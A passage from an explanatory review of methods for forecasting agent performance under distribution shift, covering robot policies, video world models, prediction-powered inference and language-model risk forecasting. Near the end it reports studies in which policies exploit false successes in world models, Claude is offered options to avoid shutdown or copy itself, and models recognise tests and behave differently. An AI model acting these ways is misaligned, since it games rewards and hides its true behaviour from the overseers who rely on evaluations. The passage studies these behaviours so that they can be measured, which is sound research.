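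They first trained a policy to turn a block in a simulated robot hand and tested it in nine variants of the simulator. The metric tracked performance almost perfectly. (The paper gives R² as −0.99, but R² can't be negative for a best-fit line, so the figure is probably a linear correlation.) They then moved to a real Shadow robotic hand, with about 500 recordings. The policies came from three training runs with *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. Each policy made 20 attempts.

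| Training run | Days of training | Transfer metric | Mean successful rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Across these eight policies, the metric's linear correlation with the number of rotations is −0.92 and its rank correlation is −0.81. The metric clearly separates the two least trained policies from the rest, but finer comparisons are less certain. Zhang and colleagues note that in the third run the metric got worse between days 5.2 and 5.8 and performance fell too, but a drop that size could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

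The metric does not predict a policy's absolute performance. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added prediction networks to policies that had already worked on the robot. One of these had a metric of 59.4 on the same recordings, the same as the third policy in the table, but it averaged 30.7 rotations, while the third policy averaged 3.95. Among the five older policies trained with the same algorithm, SAC, it performed best but had only the second-best metric. The metric also can't be compared across algorithms, because the prediction networks had different architectures.

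For a harder task with a Rubik's cube, the metric ranked three policies correctly. It also correctly ranked eight deployments of one policy on hands in different states of wear, which averaged between 4.3 and 20.3 rotations. But Zhang and colleagues calculated the metric from recordings of those same eight deployments, so they could have counted the rotations directly.

The metric is most useful for choosing how to train. On the robot, policies averaged 2.5 rotations when trained with one fixed setting for each simulator parameter, 5.6 with a fixed range of settings, and 25.0 with automatic randomization. The metric ranked the three methods in the same order using only the recordings. With automatic randomization, the score on the metric reached the average for fixed settings after 18 hours and the average for fixed ranges after 40, and then continued to improve.

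The metric can also help decide when to stop training. In the first run, the range of simulated conditions kept widening after day 3.8, but the metric barely improved and the extra training brought no clear gain on the robot. But a low value early in training means little, because the metric dips at the start, when the policy is still nearly random.

### Extrapolating from performance under the shift

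If the agent has already started work in the new conditions, its first results can help predict later ones. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) uses one method to measure how much a shift harms performance and another to forecast later performance.

The first method, *difference-in-differences*, compares agents that experience the shift with a control group that does not:

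$$\text{effect} = (\text{shifted}_{\text{after}} - \text{shifted}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{after}} - \text{control}_{\text{before}}).$$

In a deterministic simulator, though not in a real warehouse, two copies of an agent with the same random seed behave identically until the shift begins. The "before" terms then cancel, and the control shows exactly what would have happened without the shift.

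Fujimoto and colleagues had agents trained with A2C and PPO play 100 games of each of several Atari titles, and from the fiftieth game on they altered the images to mislead the agents. The PPO agents' performance generally fell at least as much as the A2C agents'. In a simulated power system run by five cooperating PPO agents, replacing one or two with agents trained in another group reduced performance only a little. Replacing three reduced it dramatically, and replacing just one with an untrained agent reduced it even more.

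The second method forecasts later episodes with *Holt's damped trend*, a standard technique for time series. After each episode it calculates the error $e_t$, the difference between the latest return $y_t$ and the forecast from one episode earlier. The error then corrects the estimates of the current level $\ell_t$ and the trend per episode $b_t$, which together give the forecast $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ for $h$ episodes ahead:

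$$e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1} - \phi b_{t-1},$$

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha \beta e_t,$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + b_t \sum_{k=1}^{h} \phi^k.$$

α and β set how quickly the estimates respond to new results, and φ, between 0 and 1, makes the trend fade. If the return is now 100 and falling by 2 per episode, the forecast with φ = 0.9 is 98.2 for the next episode and eventually levels off at 82. If the trend did not fade, the forecast for 100 episodes ahead would be −100.

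Fujimoto and colleagues forecast 100 episodes ahead and put a 99% prediction interval around each forecast, because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. They count one agent as significantly better than another only if the intervals don't overlap. When the misleading images appeared at random, PPO had the higher forecast in most games, but the difference was significant only in Pong. They do not check the forecasts against later episodes, so it is unknown how often the intervals contain the actual result.

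This kind of forecast extrapolates from the agent's own results under the shift, so the agent must already have run there. It also assumes that conditions will keep changing as they have so far. This assumption also limits forecasts made from other policies' logs. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that off-policy estimators relying mainly on recent data become significantly biased when predicting the distant future, because the environment may later change in ways those data don't reflect.

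## Predicting from simulators and learned world models

Instead of waiting for an agent's first results in the new conditions, a forecaster can run the agent in a model of those conditions. In a simulation of the crowded warehouse floor, a fixed policy can make a thousand attempts before anyone moves a robot there. The forecast is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\hat{D}_O = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{S}(x_i).$$

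The scenarios $x_i$ come from the operating conditions, and $\hat{S}(x_i)$ is 1 if the simulated attempt counts as a success and 0 otherwise.

The policy chooses its actions from simulated observations, so its actions affect what it sees next, as in the real environment. Forecasts from first images don't account for this. But the forecaster must assume that the model responds to each action much as the real environment would, at least in the ways that determine success. If the difference in dynamics is known, the simulation lemma can bound the gap between simulated and real performance. For long attempts, that bound is usually too loose to be useful, so most of the evidence about the accuracy of these forecasts comes from comparing simulated results with real ones.

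Running more simulated attempts reduces only the sampling error. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, but the forecast can still be off by 30 points if the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, or if whoever judges the attempts counts dropped boxes as deliveries.

### Physics engines and video models

To build a conventional simulator, engineers specify the shape, mass and friction of every object by hand, and a physics engine calculates how the objects move. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can apply an exact rule for success. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. For example, a cup counts as being on its coaster if it is within 3.5 centimetres horizontally and 1.5 centimetres vertically of the right spot and both grippers are open.

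Building such a simulator takes a lot of work. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, point out that someone has to create a digital copy of every object, that soft objects are hard to simulate, and that making the images realistic enough can take months.

A *world model* replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network that has learned to predict what the robot will observe after each action. Most recent world models for robots are video generators trained further on robot recordings. They need only a picture of the new scene to start from, which people can edit.

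Physics engines and video models have different weaknesses. If the boxes in a warehouse become three times as heavy but look the same, someone who knows the new weight can enter it into a physics engine. A video model that starts from a picture of the boxes will predict whatever usually happened to similar-looking boxes in its training videos. However, a video model can show a crumpled towel that nobody has measured.

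### One attempt inside a video model

Choromanski and colleagues used Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, after training it further on robot recordings. An attempt in changed conditions runs as follows:

1. An image editor changes a photograph from the robot's overhead camera, for instance by adding a pink brush to the table.
2. A second version of Veo generates matching images for the robot's other three cameras.
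3. The policy receives the four images and an instruction, such as to put the brush in the bowl, and outputs up to one second of movements.
4. The video model receives the images and the robot's planned positions, and generates the next frames for all four cameras.
5. The policy receives the new images and chooses its next movements. This loop continues until the video is 8 seconds long.
6. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

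Because the generated images go back into the model, errors accumulate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied episodes made of 20 to 30 generated segments. If each segment had a 99% chance of staying faithful to reality, about 78% of 25-segment episodes would still be faithful at the end. Ma and colleagues found that models that produced good short clips often lost track of objects or the camera position within 40 seconds.

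Judging thousands of videos by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. Zhang and colleagues had two such models label each video as a success or failure. The models agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and an expert labeled the rest.

Ma and colleagues trained an automatic judge to imitate human scores from 0 to 3. A video scores 3 if it shows the same outcome as the real attempt and looks right, 2 if only the outcome is right, 1 if only the appearance is right, and 0 if neither is. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. But a judge that is off by one level can still be wrong about the outcome, because one level is all that separates a wrong outcome (1) from a right one (2).

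### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo world model

Choromanski and colleagues checked their forecasts against more than 1,600 attempts on real two-armed robots. The eight policies were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which learned by imitating demonstrations that people gave over 12 months by remotely controlling robots.

The first comparison used five tasks with objects and backgrounds like those in the training data, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates, but the predictions were too low.

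The researchers tested five of the policies under four kinds of unfamiliar condition. They put a red, green or blue cloth in the background, added a soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size, added a larger soft toy of 10 to 12 inches, or asked the robot to handle an object absent from its training, such as a toy jeep or a teacup. They edited the images to show these changes, then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could on real tables.

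They measured errors in ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of case $i$ and $\hat{R}_i$ the predicted one. Two cases violate the ranking if the prediction puts them in the wrong order, and the size of the violation is the difference between their real rates. The score averages the worst violation for each case:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat{R}_i < \hat{R}_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

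Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60%, 50% and 20%, and predicted rates of 40%, 45% and 10%. The first two are predicted in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. The best possible score is 0. Unlike a rank correlation, this score penalizes a swap between two nearly equal policies only slightly.

For the policy that did best in familiar conditions, the video model predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the coloured cloths more, and the unfamiliar objects the most. The real attempts confirmed this order, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a linear correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change. Swapping two of four conditions whose real success rates differed by 12 points would produce a violation of that size. The correlation is very uncertain because it rests on so few conditions.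 Even with five, a 95% interval around 0.86 would run from about −0.1 to 0.99.

The predicted rates were again too low, so the forecast was more useful for finding the most damaging change than for estimating a failure rate. RoboART also edits first images, but it only measures how unfamiliar they look, while the video model shows the rest of the attempt, including why it fails. For example, when told to pick up the pink brush, the simulated robot reached for a banana it had seen in training. Many of the failures with new objects were like this.

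Choromanski and colleagues also compared the five policies separately under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for the backgrounds and toys. The policies were hardest to tell apart on new objects because all of them did badly. If each policy makes 20 attempts and succeeds in roughly 10% of them, the standard error of its observed success rate is about 7 percentage points, which can easily hide the differences between policies. A weak correlation would then be poor evidence about the video model's quality. It would also matter less in practice, because none of the five policies would be good enough to deploy on new objects.

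The researchers also looked for harmful behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching quickly for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. Such a search can reveal harmful failures that no one had thought to test for, but the researchers chose the scenes to provoke them, so the results do not show how often they would occur in use.

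### What the correlations compare

Other groups report similar or higher correlations, but most of these compare policies in conditions that the world model already knows.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 30 hours of recordings of a robot playing with objects, unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposed tasks such as stacking a block, and a general-purpose policy attempted them. The researchers then compared predicted and real success rates for 18 other policies, all trained on human demonstrations of varying number and quality, using 50 simulated and 20 real attempts per policy. The linear correlation was 0.88, with a 95% interval, given 18 policies, of about 0.69 to 0.95. With only 20 real attempts per policy, even a perfect model's predictions would not correlate perfectly with the measured success rates. The robot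 and objects were the same as in the play recordings, so the study tests predictions for new policies rather than new conditions.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a video model's predictions with results from the RoboTwin simulator instead of a real robot. Four vision-language-action policies, which usually learn from demonstrations, supplied 240 action sequences for three tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. The video model predicted the outcome of each sequence, and people judged the videos. Over the 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, the mean error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline, and the rank correlation was 0.94. Each combination had ten sequences on average, so 7.1 points is less than one wrong outcome in ten. However, the video model was trained partly on RoboTwin recordings, and it received finished action sequences.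 If the policies never saw the generated images, the test left out the feedback that makes errors accumulate.

Ma and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.88 between automatic measures of video quality and average human scores (from 0 to 3) across entries to a competition for world models. These correlations do not involve success rates. The best single measure was whether objects stayed recognisable from frame to frame. Background steadiness correlated negatively with the human score (−0.45), partly because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but ignores every action. The real attempts behind these scores came from policies trained on real-robot data, and the test episodes used new layouts of the same eight tasks.

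| Study | Compared with | One case in the correlation | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | One kind of change, for a single policy | Linear, 0.86 | New backgrounds, toys and objects |
| Yin and colleagues | Real robot | One policy | Linear, 0.88 | Familiar |
| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator | One task, policy and setting | Rank, 0.94 | Simulator included in training |
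| Ma and colleagues | Human scores of videos | One world model | Linear, up to 0.88 | New layouts of familiar tasks |

Pooling easy and hard tasks can raise the correlation between predicted and actual success rates even when the predictions are useless for comparing policies. Suppose every policy succeeds in about 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another. A model that distinguishes only the easy task from the hard one, and orders the policies at random within each, will still have a correlation close to 1 over all the cases.

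Zhang and colleagues avoided this by calculating the correlation across five policies within each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, then averaging the results. The best of seven world models reached 0.60, and the other six were between −0.31 and 0.26. Results from a second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall. The models and tasks differ from those in the other studies, so pooling may not be the only reason for the lower figures.

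### Invented successes

A video generated by a learned world model may show a cup rising with a gripper that closed beside it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common error of models trained on human demonstrations. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few missed grasps for a model to learn from.

The effect on a forecast depends on how good the policy is. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of failures that the model shows as successes, and $m$ the share of successes that it shows as failures. Then

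$$\hat{p} = (1 - m)\,p + h\,(1 - p) = h + (1 - m - h)\,p.$$

If the model predicts success for 10% of the attempts that would fail and makes no other errors, it predicts 82% for a policy that succeeds in 80% of attempts, and 28% for one that succeeds in 20%. It overestimates the weaker policy more because that policy fails more often. If $h$ and $m$ are the same for every policy, all the predictions lie on a straight line, so both correlations are 1 despite the error.

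The baseline results in DreamTrue fit this pattern closely. Their best-fit line was $\hat{p} = 0.087 + 0.919\,p$, as expected if the baseline turned about 9% of failures into successes and got nearly all real successes right. The line for Li and colleagues' own model was $\hat{p} = -0.009 + 1.032\,p$, almost exactly the diagonal $\hat{p} = p$.

To address this, Yin and colleagues recorded more failures. A robot left to play often misses, drops or knocks over objects, and a model trained on six hours of such play predicted missed grasps more accurately than one trained on six hours of demonstrations.

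Li and colleagues instead altered recorded movements so that the gripper would end up in the wrong place. No video exists of what would have happened, so they trained a vision-language model on human labels to detect impossible events, such as an object hanging in the air, and used reinforcement learning to make the video model produce fewer of them. In tests with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%. The best competing model had 7.5%, or only two more videos. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for their model HF-WM in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They alter the position of the gripper or the moment it closes, then reward videos that follow the altered movement and look physically possible.

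These rewards favour plausible videos, which can still be wrong. After a weak grasp, the cup might slip or hold, and both look natural. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge uses only images, so it may accept a wrong outcome when something blocks the view.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model can learn to exploit failed attempts that the model wrongly shows as successes. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned an imitation policy inside their own world model, its real success rates rose by up to 65%. In the model trained on demonstrations, however, the policy began to exploit these false successes, and its real success rate fell. A world model may therefore overestimate the performance of an agent trained inside it, even if it gives good forecasts for other policies.

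World models can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The Veo model's predictions were too low, so a forecaster needs to measure a model's error before correcting for it.

### Where a policy starts to fail

A world model can rank policies correctly and still miss the conditions in which a good policy fails. In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested this using conventional simulators as the reference, because they can change one property of a scene without altering the rest. The policies were robot models fine-tuned on recorded trajectories.

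The researchers started from a scene in which a policy succeeded and changed the position, orientation or size of one object in small steps. In RoboTwin, for example, they moved the object 4 centimetres or turned it 20 degrees at a time. They ran the policy ten times at each step and looked for neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. From these they chose 60 *boundary pairs*, 20 for each kind of change.

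Some of these differences would have been due to chance, because ten attempts give a rough estimate and the researchers had picked the largest gaps. So they kept the list of pairs fixed, ran the policy ten more times on each member of every pair, and counted only the new results. They then ran the same policy ten times on each member in each of seven world models.

This gave 7 × 60 = 420 comparisons for RoboTwin. In 400 (95.2%), the world model showed a smaller change in the success rate than the simulator. In one case, a policy picked up a bottle in every attempt when the bottle was turned by −60 degrees and in none at −80 degrees. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

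The models often got even the direction wrong. The best model for each kind of change was right in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, counting "no change" as wrong. Repeated runs of the simulator agreed in 95 to 100% of cases. In LIBERO, a simulator with a single robot arm, no model was right in more than 17.5% of cases for any kind of change. Some of the predictions there were too low. When a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, the actual success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, while three models predicted 0% at both angles.

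The 95.2% is weaker evidence than the size of the errors. If the simulator's success rate falls from 100% to 0%, no prediction can overstate the change, so any error counts as an understatement. The 420 comparisons also share the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent, as Zhang and colleagues note. For RoboTwin, the predicted change differed from the simulator's by an average of 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 0.5 to 2 points between repeated runs of the simulator.

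The world models ran only at the two ends of each pair, so the test also cannot distinguish a misplaced boundary from a missing one. A model in which the bottle becomes impossible to grasp between −80 and −100 degrees would predict 100% success at both ends and fail the test. Yet if the bottle's angle in use is spread evenly from −120 to 120 degrees, placing that boundary 20 degrees too far out would change the forecast by only about 8 points. Missing the boundary would change it by about 17 points if the policy fails at every angle beyond −80 degrees, or somewhat more if failure starts earlier.

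This may partly explain why the Veo study had better results. It averaged over many scenes for each kind of change, so errors in locating individual boundaries could partly cancel. It also used a different video model. Zhang and colleagues further trained all seven of their models on expert recordings, which probably contain few failures. The seven did not include PlayWorld or DreamTrue. They caution that their results describe complete systems on a limited set of tasks, and they did not run the boundary test on a real robot.

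They did use a real humanoid robot, along with both simulators, to check whether world models reproduce why and at what stage a policy fails. In one RoboTwin task, where a robot arranges blocks by size, a policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of attempts and failed to place a block in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have spent time improving placing instead of grasping.

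### Correcting a simulator with paired real trials

A few real trials can remove a simulator's average error if each has a simulated twin. The forecaster draws $n$ scenarios at random from the operating conditions and runs the policy in each one twice, in reality and in simulation. For a video model, this means photographing the real scene at the start and beginning the simulation from that photograph. The forecaster also simulates $N$ further scenarios from the same conditions. The corrected estimate is

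$$\hat{D}_O = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{S}(\tilde{x}_j)}_{\text{simulation only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ S(x_i) - \hat{S}(x_i) \right]}_{\text{average error in the pairs}}.$$

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the simulator is, because the second term measures and cancels the bias of the first.

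Suppose a robot makes 50 real attempts on the crowded warehouse floor, each with a simulated twin. The numbers are invented.

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 24 | 5 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 20 |

The robot succeeded in 25 real attempts (50%) and 29 simulated ones (58%), so the simulator was 8 points too optimistic. If another 1,000 simulated attempts have a success rate of 62%, the corrected forecast is 54%. Its standard error is

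$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(S - \hat{S})}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{S})}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1136}{50} + \frac{0.2356}{1000}} \approx 5.0 \text{ points}.$$

The 50 real attempts alone would give a standard error of 7.1 points, and reaching 5.0 without the simulator would take about 100 real attempts.

The saving depends on how often the two outcomes match in the same scenario. If the simulator had been wrong in 16 of the 50 pairs instead of 6, with the same 8-point bias, the standard error would be 8.1 points, which is higher than if the forecaster ignored the simulator. The forecaster can avoid this by multiplying every simulated result in the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. In this example the best value is about 0.35, which lowers the standard error to 6.6 points.

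A high correlation across policies therefore does not guarantee any saving. A simulator could match every policy's real average exactly even if the policies fail in different scenarios in simulation than on the real robot, and the best λ would then be 0.

The correction requires real trials in the new conditions, so it can reduce the testing needed there but not replace it. Paired trials from the old conditions are a poor substitute, because the simulator's error may change along with the conditions. The bottle in WorldFailBench is an extreme example. Suppose a forecaster had run paired trials only at −60 degrees, where the policy always succeeded, and used them to correct one of the two world models that predicted a 20-point drop between −60 and −80 degrees. The corrected forecast for −80 degrees would have been 80% success, but the policy failed every trial there.

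## Predicting language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers first train the model to continue text. They can then use reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards, but rewards are hard to obtain for other tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the example of an online form that appears to go through without any sign of whether the agent filled in each field correctly. They write that most current language agents therefore learn from expert demonstrations instead. A forecaster predicting how an agent will perform on such a website has the same difficulty, because nobody can tell which past attempts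 succeeded.

Three numbers described every scenario for the robot arm, but there is no agreed set of numbers for describing a scenario in which a language-model agent is asked to find out why a program crashes. That scenario includes the wording of the request, the code, the tools and any web page the agent opens. Without such numbers, a forecaster cannot divide scenarios into cells and count the successes in each, or measure how far the untested scenarios are from the tested ones.

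A single attempt can also depend on hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In an attempt this long, a tiny error in the estimate for one step can become a large error in the forecast.

Harmful failures can be too rare to appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

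### Demand scales for tasks and ability profiles for models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose describing text tasks with a common set of 18 scales. The approach resembles the profiles of the Animal-AI agents, but uses more general demands than navigation and vision. Eleven scales measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the task is to have already appeared in books, tests or online, and *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

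Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to assign the levels for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written rubrics. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions in which no other demand is higher and fit a curve to the success rate at each level ℓ:

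$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\ell - a)}}.$$

The ability $a$ is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as the demand level rises. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers added many copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3. This again assumes the stability premise, with demand levels as the contexts.

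Zhou and colleagues make the forecast with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are a question's 18 levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, nine of which had learned partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. For comparison, they trained another language model to predict the outcome of each question directly from its text.

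The AUC in the table measures how well the forecasts separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The *calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates among questions with similar forecasts. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions left out of the fitting | AUC from demand levels | Calibration error from demand levels | AUC from question text |
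|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | much lower |

Forecasts based on the demand levels degrade less under a shift than forecasts based on the text, and the forest trains in seconds. But an AUC of 0.75 means that if we pair a question the model will get right with one it will get wrong, the forecast favours the wrong one in one pair out of four. The forecast success rate over a whole set of questions is more dependable, because its error cannot exceed the calibration error for that set. The error for a single benchmark within the set may be larger.

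On whole benchmarks, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The larger drop matters for forecasts about agents because many agents now run on reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to gaps in their 20 benchmarks, which leave many combinations of demands untested and include few questions that are too hard for the best models. They expect better coverage to restore the accuracy, but they have not yet shown this.

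The researchers also did not test agents. The models answered text questions, and the researchers acknowledge that only a modest number of the benchmarks involve interaction or decisions that adapt to events. Task length alone could lower an agent's success rate. A model that gets a single addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although both tasks demand the same level of arithmetic skill. The volume scale is meant to capture this effect, but an agent's workload also depends on its own choices. One agent may finish a task in 20 calls and another may need 200, and that number can't be determined by applying a rubric to the request.

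### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A test set without failures can still contain queries that would sometimes cause one, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, $p$. They measure it by sampling many answers to the query or, if the behaviour is one specific answer, by calculating that answer's probability directly from the network. Every query then has a risk between 0 and 1, even if nobody has seen it cause a failure.

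Let $Q(n)$ be the risk that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. To estimate $Q(n)$ for an $n$ larger than the test set, Jones and colleagues convert each risk to a score and assume that the highest scores follow a pattern common among extreme values:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since one query in $n$ exceeds the threshold, setting the probability to $1/n$ and converting back gives

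$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so $k$ is positive and the worst risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a risk of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 query a risk of 0.1%. The negative logarithms of these risks are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.89, a risk of about 2% for the worst of 100,000 queries. If the second measurement had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast would have been 5.9%. The method is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test because it relies on so few of them.

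The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance and tested two of Anthropic's chat models along with their base versions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts were off by 3.5 powers of ten or more on average. Most of these risks were tiny, however, and the average error was below 2 percentage points. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

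For a developer, the more relevant figure may be the probability of at least one failure among all $n$ queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20.

A second experiment came closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set its role. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the model only picked answers rather than acting on them, and the researchers caution that it may respond differently in open-ended situations.

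The method forecasts risk over a larger number of queries, assuming they come from the same distribution as the test queries. But people who want harmful answers will change their queries in response to the model. The method also assumes that risk rises smoothly beyond the sample. If one query in a million contains a phrase that reliably triggers the behaviour, a forecast based on the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries would miss it. Agents also require more computation, because each sample is a whole attempt at a task instead of a single answer. Measuring 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would take 100,000 attempts, and that would still be too few to measure risks far below 1% in each scenario.

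### When a model recognises a test

Worn tyres spoiled the delivery robot's forecast because they were rarer in testing than in use. A model's belief that it is in a test can do the same. Let $q_\tau$ be the share of test scenarios that the model takes for a test, and $q_O$ the share of real ones. If its rate of harmful failure is $r_1$ when it believes it is in a test and $r_0$ otherwise, then

$$\text{forecast} - \text{true rate} = (q_\tau - q_O)(r_1 - r_0).$$

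For example, a model might recognise 90% of tests, wrongly identify 5% of real requests as tests, and cause harm 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time when it doesn't. The tests would then show a harm rate of 0.29%, while the rate in real use would be 1.9%.

The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Such detection matters to a forecast only if it changes what the model does.

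Much of the evidence concerns whether models recognize that they are being tested, rather than how this recognition affects their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public parameters and found that some layers in each distinguished evaluation from ordinary use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model had stated so often that it was in a test that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

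A model may recognise a test from the task or from its surroundings. To separate the two, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, took tasks that the institute's staff had given to a coding agent and ran them in an evaluation environment. If a model judges these runs to be tests more often than it judges the original work to be a test, the difference must come from the surroundings. The study warns that some clues in the task may be unavoidable. A model may reasonably suspect a test when the stakes are so high that nobody yet entrusts such work to models.

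### Forecasts checked after release

One remedy is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take recent conversations with an old model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast. It needs no weighting because the conversations are a random sample of recent use.

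Simulated conversations also largely lack the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional evaluations.

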